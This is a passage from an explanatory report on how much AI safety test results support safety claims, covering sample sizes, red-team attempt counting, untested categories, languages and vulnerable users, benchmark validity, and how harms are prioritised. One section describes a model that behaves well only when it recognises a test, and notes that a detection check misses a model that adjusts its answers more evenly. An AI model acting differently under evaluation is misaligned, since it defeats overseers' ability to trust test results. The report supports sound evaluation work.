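Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 300 prompts from 30 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 158. That raises the bound after a clean result from 1% to 1.9%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula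 is only a rough method. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates, gives about 1.4% for the same case. If the language model always treated all versions of a template alike, the effective sample size would be 30 and the bound would be 9.5%.

An evaluator cannot estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no failures, so they have to take it from an earlier test or assume a cautious value.

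When there are some failures, the clustered standard error does the same job. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is 1 if the model failed on prompt i and 0 if it passed, and s̄ is the overall failure rate. The sum runs over all pairs of different prompts from the same template, counting each pair in both orders.

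Suppose an evaluator writes ten prompts from each of ten templates, and the model fails on all ten prompts from one template and on no others. The failure rate is 10%, and the ordinary standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. To account for correlation within templates, the evaluator takes each ordered pair of different prompts from the same template, multiplies their deviations from the failure rate, and sums the products. The pairs from the failed template add 90 × 0.9² = 72.9 to the sum, and the pairs from the other nine add 9 × 90 × 0.1² = 8.1. Dividing the total of 81 by 100² gives 0.0081. Adding the square of the ordinary standard error, 0.0009, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, the same as ten independent prompts would give at that failure rate.

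The correction can be just as large in practice. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and almost twice the ordinary error on a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages. Harm tests that translate one set of prompts into many languages have the same structure.

Even the clustered formula is unreliable in small tests. In the example with ten templates, it gives a 95% interval from about −9% to 29%, even though a failure rate can't be negative. Bowyer and colleagues tried several methods on small clustered samples, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

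Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Asking 300 prompts ten times each produces 3,000 answers but covers only 300 prompts. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. That is compatible with a rate of 0.3% to 3.1% of prompts. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user, who typically gets one response, would see a harmful one.

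Repeats are still useful for learning about particular prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers on 92.5% of prompts, and three answers matched it on 95%. But three answers aren't enough to find occasional failures, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time will produce none in three tries 97% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cautions that a benchmark with three samples per prompt can find no failures on many prompts yet provide little evidence about sustained use. Extra calls are generally better used on new prompts when estimating the overall failure rate, and on repeats when learning what happens if someone keeps asking the same thing.

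A clean result is also weaker if the grader misses harmful answers. If it detects 80% of them, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers for 300 prompts rises from 1% to about 1.2%. If it detects half, the bound rises to 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of any report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. Conversely, a grader that flags harmless answers can make a safe model look dangerous.

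The weakest assumption is that test prompts resemble real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. But without reason to think that a model fails about as often on users' requests as on the test prompts, a clean result puts no limit on failures after release, and the figures of 2,500 and 100,000 are meaningless.

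### Forecasting failures that the test never showed

Scoring answers only as pass or fail throws information away. A model may refuse two prompts in a test but be far more likely to comply with one of them on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a small test.

Jones and colleagues first estimate p, the probability that a prompt leads to the harmful behaviour, for each test prompt. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. These points usually lie close to a straight line. By extending the line, they can estimate the score of the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 or 100,000 after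 testing only 1,000.

From the estimated probabilities, they calculate the chance that at least one of n requests leads to harm:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. Across 10,000 requests that each have a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores. An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but a count of zero failures would not have produced any estimate.

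The forecasting method needs more information per prompt than a pass-or-fail test. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute for anyone who can see the probabilities the model gives to each word. Evaluators with only black-box access would have to sample answers instead. When the researchers sampled answers, they needed 100 to 500 per prompt. At 100 answers each, a budget of 12,000 calls would cover 120 prompts in a single category, so forecasting also reduces breadth.

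*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the risk of rare failures with fewer samples. It uses importance sampling, which steers the model towards harmful answers and then corrects the estimate for the steering. This gives the risk from prompts the evaluator already has, and Jones and colleagues' method could use those estimates to forecast the risk from prompts nobody has tried.

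Forecasting by extending a line works only if the trend continues, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe two ways it may not. The highest scores may curve away from the line beyond the tested range, or users may send a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In one of their experiments, optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts would contain none of them 87% of the time, but 891 prompts after release would include at least one 94% of the time. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based on the common prompts can work.

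The problem also occurs outside constructed cases. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecasts accurate, which cut the squared error on these prompts to about a third for one small model. An outside evaluator who can't retrain the model can't do this.

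Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Going from 12,000 prompts to ten million requests is an increase of about 830 times, just within that range, but starting from 300 prompts makes it more than 33,000 times, which is far outside it. The researchers also assumed that users would keep sending the same mix of prompts and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model.

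### Counting attempts in adversarial tests

A real attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, so the chance of success depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. One evaluator could therefore report an attack success rate of 1% and another a rate of 63% for the same model and attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because they compare unlike things.

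A red-team report therefore needs to state how many attempts the testers made, what tools they had and what counted as success, and to distinguish attempts from independent trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one campaign, which Kaur counts as a single trial. If different people run ten campaigns of 100 attempts each without sharing what they learn, and all ten fail, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that the next such campaign succeeds. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would wrongly lower that bound to 0.3%.

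A red-teaming campaign that fails to break a model can still be strong evidence that the model is acceptable, if the campaign would probably have broken an unsafe one. Kaur imagines a campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable model 10% of the time. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide when the failure rate in question is one in 1,000. If skilled red teaming worked that well, an evaluator could test many categories in depth. But if the campaign also broke acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

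Kaur made up these percentages to illustrate the calculation. To measure real ones, an evaluator would have to run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability and one known to be acceptable. Kaur says developers routinely build models with the dangerous ability but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them.

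## How far a safety claim reaches beyond what was tested

A clean result limits the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. Developers often go on to make a safety claim, a published statement that a model is safe or safe enough. Getting from "the model passed these tests" to "the model is safe" takes four further premises:

1. The tests measure the harms they are named after.
2. The prompts and people in the tests resemble those the model will meet in use.
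3. The model does about as well in untested categories as in tested ones.
4. The model that the developer tested is the one it released.

A coverage gap can leave part of a safety claim unsupported. Evaluators have no evidence about a category of harm if they skipped it or if its only test measures something else. If they left out a group of users, the claim is a guess for that group. If the developer changed the model after testing it, the new version may have gaps in every category.

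### Whether the tests measure the harm

Researchers can check the first premise by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Two tests of bias should rank models in roughly the same order, and a test of reasoning should rank them less similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests order the models identically, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

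Accuracy on the stereotype benchmark BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Its average correlations with the two groups differed by 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because its reading comprehension is poor, and a model with good comprehension will answer correctly whatever its biases. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, so a developer can appear to have tested for bias when it has mostly measured reasoning.

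The researchers reached a similar conclusion about DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks a model to use details such as race, gender and education to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000. A model that knows more about real inequality may produce larger gaps between groups and so score worse. This result deserves less weight than the one for BBQ because the researchers noticed this pattern in the same data they then used to test it, whereas earlier work had already raised the suspicion about BBQ.

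A test's scoring rule can also make its results a poor measure of what it is meant to test. In R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly judged 97% of the harmless records to be safe but scored only 0.702. A developer could therefore cite an F1 of 0.69 as evidence that its model recognises danger, even if the model labels every record unsafe.

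### One untested category in ten

Suppose the tests are valid and a model passes 99% of the items in nine harm categories. Nobody has tested the tenth. If all ten count equally and x is the unknown pass rate in the tenth, then:

overall pass rate = 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × x

Suppose a developer tests a model on nine of ten equally sized categories of harm, and the model passes 99% of the items. Its overall pass rate could be anywhere from 89.1%, if it fails every item in the tenth category, to 99.1%, if it passes them all. The developer will naturally report 99%, but that is the overall rate only if the model also passes 99% of the untested items. The true failure rate could be as high as 10.9%, almost eleven times the reported 1%.

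More testing in the nine covered categories would barely narrow the overall range. With 300 items in each, sampling error would put the pass rate for those nine between about 98.5% and 99.3%, which widens the overall range only slightly, to between 88.7% and 99.4%. Even a million items per category would leave a range ten points wide. But if 300 representative prompts in the tenth category produced no failures, the zero-failure bound would raise the bottom of the original range from 89.1% to about 99%.

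The width of the range equals the share of use that was not tested. If 40% of a model's users write in untested languages, the same 99% on tested use is compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 59.4% to 99.4%. If the only untested use is conversations about self-harm, and these make up 1% of the total, the range shrinks to between 98.0% and 99.0%. Rare and severe harms still need their own figures, because the overall rate counts a failure in one of those conversations the same as a rude reply.

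A model can do well in every category tested and badly in one that was left out, as results from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five safety tests, show. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1. It scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on four of the tests but 0.40 on HarmBench, the set of harmful requests. Without HarmBench, Grok-4 would have averaged 0.95, and all six models with published scores would have averaged between 0.95 and 0.98, even though their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. The other four tests barely reflected that difference because nearly every model does well on them. This problem is common. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to separate them.

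### Other languages

Safety claims about languages other than English often rely on English tests or on collections that include many languages. Onuoha and colleagues audited such resources and found no native-language material on self-harm in Hausa or Swahili. They argue that evaluators should inspect each language within a dataset separately. The number of datasets that include a language can overstate its coverage. Swahili appears in ten of the audited resources and French in only eight, but one Swahili resource of 101,014 items merges three collections that the audit already included. For Hausa, one test's paper describes 986 prompts, of which 300 are available, and the test's automatic grader agreed with human graders only 69.4% of the time.

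Translation quality also varies between languages, even under the same procedure. In the UbuntuGuard dataset, Hausa and Swahili went through the same translation and checking steps, but the Swahili policy texts scored 93.3 for translation quality and the Hausa ones scored 66.4, below the dataset's threshold for acceptance. A model may respond harmlessly to a badly translated request only because the translation obscured what was being asked.

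Safe behaviour sometimes spreads to new languages, at least after somebody measures the problem. Onuoha and colleagues cite a test in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful Swahili prompts. When other researchers repeated the test in 2026, newer models resisted most single translated prompts. But over several turns of conversation, the models still gave harmful answers 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Developers seem to have fixed the failure that an existing test could reveal.

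Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, varied language and tense together. They started with 60 harmful requests set in Nigeria, such as requests about local fraud schemes and home-made guns. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions. Each request appeared in both languages and in four framings: present, past, future, and a convoluted mixture of times. This made 480 prompts for each of three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 answers, and the table gives the share graded safe.

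| Model | English, all framings | Hausa, all framings | Hausa, past | Hausa, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | 16.7% | 48.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.1% | 44.6% | 21.7% | 76.7% |

GPT-5.1 was clearly less safe in Hausa than in English. Gemini 3 Pro barely changed, and Claude was somewhat safer, though its gain is half the size of GPT-5.1's loss and may be partly due to chance. Faruna's small test, which used different prompts, had found a large drop in safety in Hausa for an older Gemini model. A developer therefore can't estimate a model's safety in Hausa by subtracting a fixed penalty from its English result, because even the direction of the change depends on the model.

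Tense affected safety more than language did. Across all three models and both languages, 40.0% of answers were safe when the prompt was in the present tense, 15.6% in the past and 57.2% in the future. The grading may explain some of this difference. One past-tense prompt is a question about how students cheated in supervised exams five years ago, and a factual answer to that isn't obviously dangerous. Two experts checked a sample of 270 answers, but their check can't remove the problem if the rubric counts accounts of past events as harmful.

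One of the published figures also can't be right. Said and Sani count 18 prompts that GPT-5.1 answered safely in English and unsafely in Hausa. But their own percentages imply 109 safe answers out of 240 in English and 74 in Hausa, so there must be at least 35 such prompts. The error understates the Hausa problem, so it doesn't weaken their main finding for GPT-5.1.

### Other users

Evaluators who score an answer without knowing who asked are assuming an average user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured what this assumption hides in advice on health and money, using questions based on Reddit posts and answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might combine debt, chronic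 illness and isolation.

OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of each answer twice on a scale from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it. Without a profile, answers scored about 5 (safe). With the profile of a low-vulnerability user, the same answers scored 5 or 6. For medium-vulnerability users, scores for financial advice stayed about the same, while scores for health advice dropped to 4. For high-vulnerability users, scores fell to 3 (somewhat unsafe) in both subjects and for all three models.

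In a second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user's circumstances to each question. They ordered the facts either by how relevant professionals considered them to safety or by how likely ordinary users said they were to mention them. Neither version closed the gap completely. Real users may do worse, since in the trial by Bean and colleagues many people's first messages left out information the model needed.

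The size of the drop is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the grader against human ratings, and they accept that the numbers depend on its instructions and on the choice of model. A grader given a list of someone's troubles may also mark down almost any advice. The direction is more believable, because advice to build up savings first can be worse for someone with large debts than for someone without debts.

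*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) looked at one group of users, people with disabilities, in more detail. The three Microsoft researchers drew up 12 categories of harm with members of this group, after workshops with more than 100 participants. They put 175 prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four annotators, with experience of several kinds of disability between them, judged the 525 answers in pairs, and a fifth person settled disagreements. The final harm rate was 23.6%.

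Many of these failures happened without an attacker. Of the answers to ordinary, well-meant questions, 13.9% were harmful. Stereotyping was the most common failure, while slurs and threats were rare. In one case, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. BBQ includes disability as one of its nine kinds of bias, so a developer could count the subject as covered, but multiple-choice questions about stereotypes can't reveal dangerous advice like this.

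A single figure for disability would also hide differences within the group. Answers about vision were harmful in 37.3% of cases, compared with 17.5% for neurodiversity and learning. The annotators gave conflicting labels to 143 of the 525 answers, disagreeing especially about pity and about whether an answer ignored someone's disability. Counting all the disputed answers as harmless would give an overall rate of 12.8%, and counting them all as harmful would give 40%. Testing more prompts wouldn't settle these disagreements, because people with relevant experience have different views of what counts as harm.

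### Other kinds of test

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in several ways. The text tests used five public benchmarks, known attack methods, prompts in 18 languages, and prompts based on regulatory frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Model | Benchmarks | Attacks | 18 languages | Regulatory prompts |
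|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

A reader who saw only the first column would expect GPT-5.2 to give a harmful answer about once in twelve prompts. Under attack it did so almost every second time. The order of the models changes as well. Ma and colleagues describe Grok 4.1 Fast as last or nearly last on every measure, but by their own figures it came second under attack. (Its last two scores are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.)

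The columns may differ in content as well as method, so the drop from the first to the second isn't a clean measure of an attack's effect. For three of the benchmarks, the researchers used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts and then sampled 100 of the rest. Scores on the unfiltered benchmarks would probably have been higher. The filter may have been unfair to Qwen3-VL in particular, since it kept prompts that were hard for a related model.

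With images, the attacks had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 92.1% of benchmark prompts that combined text and pictures, and to 97.2% of the attacks. A developer that used the effect of attacks on text to predict their effect on images would have been wrong about both its size and its direction.

The effect of conversation length also varies by model. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks spread over several messages. With several messages, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but finding that some models do better over several messages doesn't simply serve that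 interest.

Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks for agents. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was among the three weakest at resisting instructions hidden in the material it read, and on R-Judge it judged only 4% of the harmless records safe, the lowest share of any model. Limited ability to finish tasks can't fully explain this small model's AgentHarm score, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse on a test of scientific knowledge and completed far more of the harmful work. As with the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared, a customer who chose an agent by one score could end up with one of the worst by another.

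### The version people use

Developers keep changing a model until its release and often afterwards. They can simply publish whether they tested the final version. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records, in its entry on biological and chemical risk, that the final rounds of evaluation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the version Anthropic released. In response to criticism in 2025, OpenAI said that the versions it tested were nearly identical to the ones it released. This is weaker support because outsiders can't judge the remaining differences.

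A safety claim based on one setting gives little evidence about another, because the same model can behave differently when its settings change. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, so that the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of attacks over several turns by 45 percentage points.

Outsiders can sometimes check, without the developer's help, whether a company has changed a model while keeping its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adapts a statistical method from school exams. It uses the answers of up to 192 models to 5,067 test items to estimate how difficult each item is and how strongly it separates safer models from less safe ones. An auditor can later give a model 40 of the items and estimate its ability again. If the estimate has moved by more than chance allows, the company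 may have changed the model. To catch a substitute with about the same ability, the auditor needs to compare its answers, item by item, with earlier answers from the original model.

The method can also expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test, and so behaves differently once released. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even when its total score looks normal. When the researchers told models to be extra cautious on some items, the check caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. They describe this behaviour as naive, and a model that adjusted its answers more evenly would escape the check. To catch it, an auditor would need an earlier estimate of its ability.

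### The case for generalisation

These examples might be too pessimistic, because developers don't train a model separately against every harmful request. If training teaches a general habit of recognising and refusing harmful requests, a good result in one category is evidence about the others. The worst case in the bounds example, where a model passes 99% of items in nine categories and fails every item in the tenth, would then be very unlikely.

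Data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues partly support this. Across 134 models, estimated ability on HarmBench had a correlation of 0.89 with estimated ability on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the differences between models on eight benchmarks, and three abilities, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Running SORRY-Bench after HarmBench therefore adds little information about which models refuse more.

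In the same analysis, a single ability fitted the data poorly, which limits how far a result generalises. Truthfulness had practically no relation to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that sounded dangerous. A claim that a model is safe because it refuses harmful requests therefore doesn't extend to false statements, and it may hide needless refusals of legitimate questions.

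Desai and colleagues found even less agreement. They grouped benchmarks by the concept their makers set out to measure. Within the groups for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmark scores were often close to zero or negative. The pattern held when they analysed older and newer models separately. A concept like bias may have several parts that needn't go together, so they don't conclude that the benchmarks are bad. But whether the tests or the concept are at fault, a good score on one bias benchmark gives little reason to expect a good score on another.

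Some of the agreement between benchmarks may come from how they are graded. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The three abilities that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified also correspond to scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as grader. The third group contains AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two scored by searching answers for set phrases, even though AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests and would seem to belong in the refusal group. The researchers interpret the third ability as handling harm that depends on context, but it may partly reflect how the phrase search works.

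Safety scores may also move together because better models do better at everything. *Safetywashing* (2024) made this worry prominent. It reduced the results of common chat models on many ability tests to one general score, which explained about 70% of the variation, and then measured how closely safety benchmarks correlated with that score. According to Desai and colleagues, many safety benchmarks followed general ability closely. Where the correlation is high, a developer can present ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

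Later work suggests that how far a safety claim reaches depends on the harm. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlate more strongly with ability tests than with one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with ability is strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation can also depend on which score is used within a benchmark. On R-Judge, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but the share of harmless records that a model cleared had a correlation of only 0.16.

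Whether a model refuses harmful requests seems to depend on more than its general ability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for scores on MMLU and a science test and still found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and on a separate test that uses known tricks to disguise harmful prompts. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, because only 19 models were tested on both. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result supports generalisation from chat to agents for that one behaviour. Wang and colleagues are rightly cautious about small samples, since R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict among their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation among 18 models was 0.02.

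Correlations between models' scores also show only whether the models that do best on one test do best on another, while a safety claim depends on how often a model fails. Suppose every model passes about 99% of items in English and 60% in Hausa, with small differences that put the models in the same order in both languages. The rank correlation would be perfect, but no one could tell from the English scores how often people who write in Hausa receive harmful answers. The generalisation found so far can help a buyer choose between two models, but calling either one safe in an untested category requires measuring its rate of harmful answers there at least once.

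### Claims that state their limits

A developer that can't afford to fill a gap in its testing can still disclose it. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing every safety score with what it measures, how evaluators calculated it and which models they tested. Onuoha and colleagues want claims about many languages to be checkable for each language. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends tying results to a fixed version of the model and setting the number of attempts before running attack tests. It also recommends reporting ability, safe behaviour and openness separately, because a combined score can hide a weak result behind a strong one, as the average did for Grok-4.

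For the model with nine tested categories, the developer could more honestly give the version and report that it passed 99% of single English prompts in those nine, with a 95% interval from 98.5% to 99.3%. The developer would also state that the tenth category was untested and put the overall pass rate between about 89% and 99%. If the developer had good reason to believe the model passes at least 90% of items in the tenth category, it could narrow that range to 98.1% to 99.1%, as long as it published the reason.

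Developers leave out which categories they did not test, as Reuel and colleagues found for social harms. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 notes that the evaluations prioritised biological risks and included no internal or external tests of chemical risk. Stating this is useful because developers commonly group chemical and biological weapons under one heading, and a reader who saw only a result for that heading would probably assume it covered both.

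General warnings are less useful than specific ones. OpenAI added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, but this is true of every model. A hospital or a school would learn more from the warning if it named the settings.

Laws and standards support the idea that a safety claim has a limited scope, but they don't make claims comparable. According to Kempermann and colleagues, the EU's AI Act ties duties to a system's intended purpose and context of use, and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, stresses the social side of AI risk. But a general chatbot has no single purpose, and they find that practical tools for assessing its risks to individual users are largely missing. *EvalSafetyGap* found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. A customer may therefore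 be unable to tell which of two developers checked more, even if both describe their tests at length.

The EU's Code of Practice supplies a common list of 22 capabilities and tendencies, which Prandi and colleagues used for their map. A developer could make a table that marks each one as tested, partly tested or untested and gives the languages and number of prompts used. The developer already has this information, so the table would cost far less than any of the missing tests.

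## How evaluators rank harm categories

A developer that has marked each category of harm as tested or untested must still decide which gap to fill first. Governments, companies and standards bodies publish lists of priority harms, but almost none publish the weights behind their lists. The lists work as rankings because evaluators test the listed harms and tend to postpone the rest.

### Criteria and weights

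Evaluators often rank harms by several criteria, which go by various names. Severity is how badly a harm hurts each victim, and likelihood is how probable the harm is. Evaluators also consider how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo the damage. The model's added contribution, often called marginal risk, is the increase in danger over what people could already do with a search engine, a textbook or an older model.

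The other two factors, ease of testing and legal duty, don't make a harm worse, but they influence which harms evaluators test first. An easy test can produce a result before release, and a developer that ignores a legal duty may be fined.

Suppose an evaluator has the time and money to test thoroughly for either help with biological weapons or unsafe medical advice, but not both. The evaluator scores both from 1 to 5 on each criterion, where a higher score is a stronger reason to test. The scores below are invented.

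| Criterion | Biological weapons | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 3 |
| Likelihood | 1 | 5 |
| People affected | 5 | 4 |
| Irreversibility | 5 | 2 |
| Added contribution | 2 | 3 |
| Ease of testing | 1 | 4 |
| Legal duty | 4 | 2 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 23 | 23 |
| **Total with severity and irreversibility doubled** | 33 | 28 |
| **Total with likelihood and ease of testing doubled** | 25 | 32 |

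Two evaluators could agree on every score in the table and still rank the two harms differently, because they weight the criteria differently. The harms tie if every criterion counts equally. Biological weapons come first if the evaluator cares most about severe, permanent damage, and medical advice comes first if the evaluator cares most about harms that are common and easy to measure.

When evaluators add up scores, a harm that could never happen still gets points for severity. Multiplying the probability of a harm by the number of victims avoids this. If a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the same model's medical advice kills 500 people a year, medical advice should rank first. But if the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected toll rises to 1,000 deaths a year and the attack should rank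 first. No existing evaluation can measure that chance to within a factor of ten, so the calculation clarifies the disagreement over ranking but doesn't settle it.

### What governments put first

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, meaning those that could cause large-scale damage. One way companies can show that they comply is to sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must assess four named risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code covers manipulation only when it is aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

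Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. They first list risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then decide whether each risk is systemic based on its features. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Speed, wide reach and damage that is hard to reverse count in favour of including a risk.

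Discrimination or damage to public mental health could get onto a developer's list this way. But the developer decides first, and each added risk means more work. The Code therefore guarantees attention to four risks and leaves the others partly to the judgement of the companies that would have to test for them. Many harms to individuals fall under other laws, including the AI Act's separate rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and lending.

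The UK government narrowed its priorities in February 2025, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute's 2025 research agenda also includes autonomous systems, influence over people's beliefs and behaviour, and society's resilience to AI. Stereotyping, privacy, working conditions and environmental harm are left mainly to regulators, universities and developers.

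The US standards agency NIST took a broader approach in its *Generative AI Profile* (July 2024). It describes 12 risks, including weapons, false statements, bias, privacy, environmental impact and intellectual property, and suggests about 200 actions for dealing with them. NIST lists the risks alphabetically rather than by importance, and leaves each organisation to set priorities according to how much risk it will tolerate. It included only risks that had some empirical evidence in 2024, which excluded speculative risks from future systems, such as loss of human control.

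NIST's evidence rule itself ranks harms, because it gives priority to those that have already happened or that researchers have studied. The EU's procedure, by contrast, can require a developer to assess a harm that has never occurred. An evaluator who follows only one of these rules will miss harms that the other would cover, though neither is obviously wrong.

### What developers track

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually explicit about its criteria. Under the April 2025 version, the company tracks a category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The framework defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The "net new" criterion is a version of added contribution.

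A harm must meet all of these conditions, and meeting one strongly can't make up for failing another. For example, a harm that hurts millions of people slightly would not qualify. Because a risk must be measurable, OpenAI could also leave a severe harm off the list if nobody knows how to test for it. The framework partly addresses this with a second list of research categories, which need more work before OpenAI can track them.

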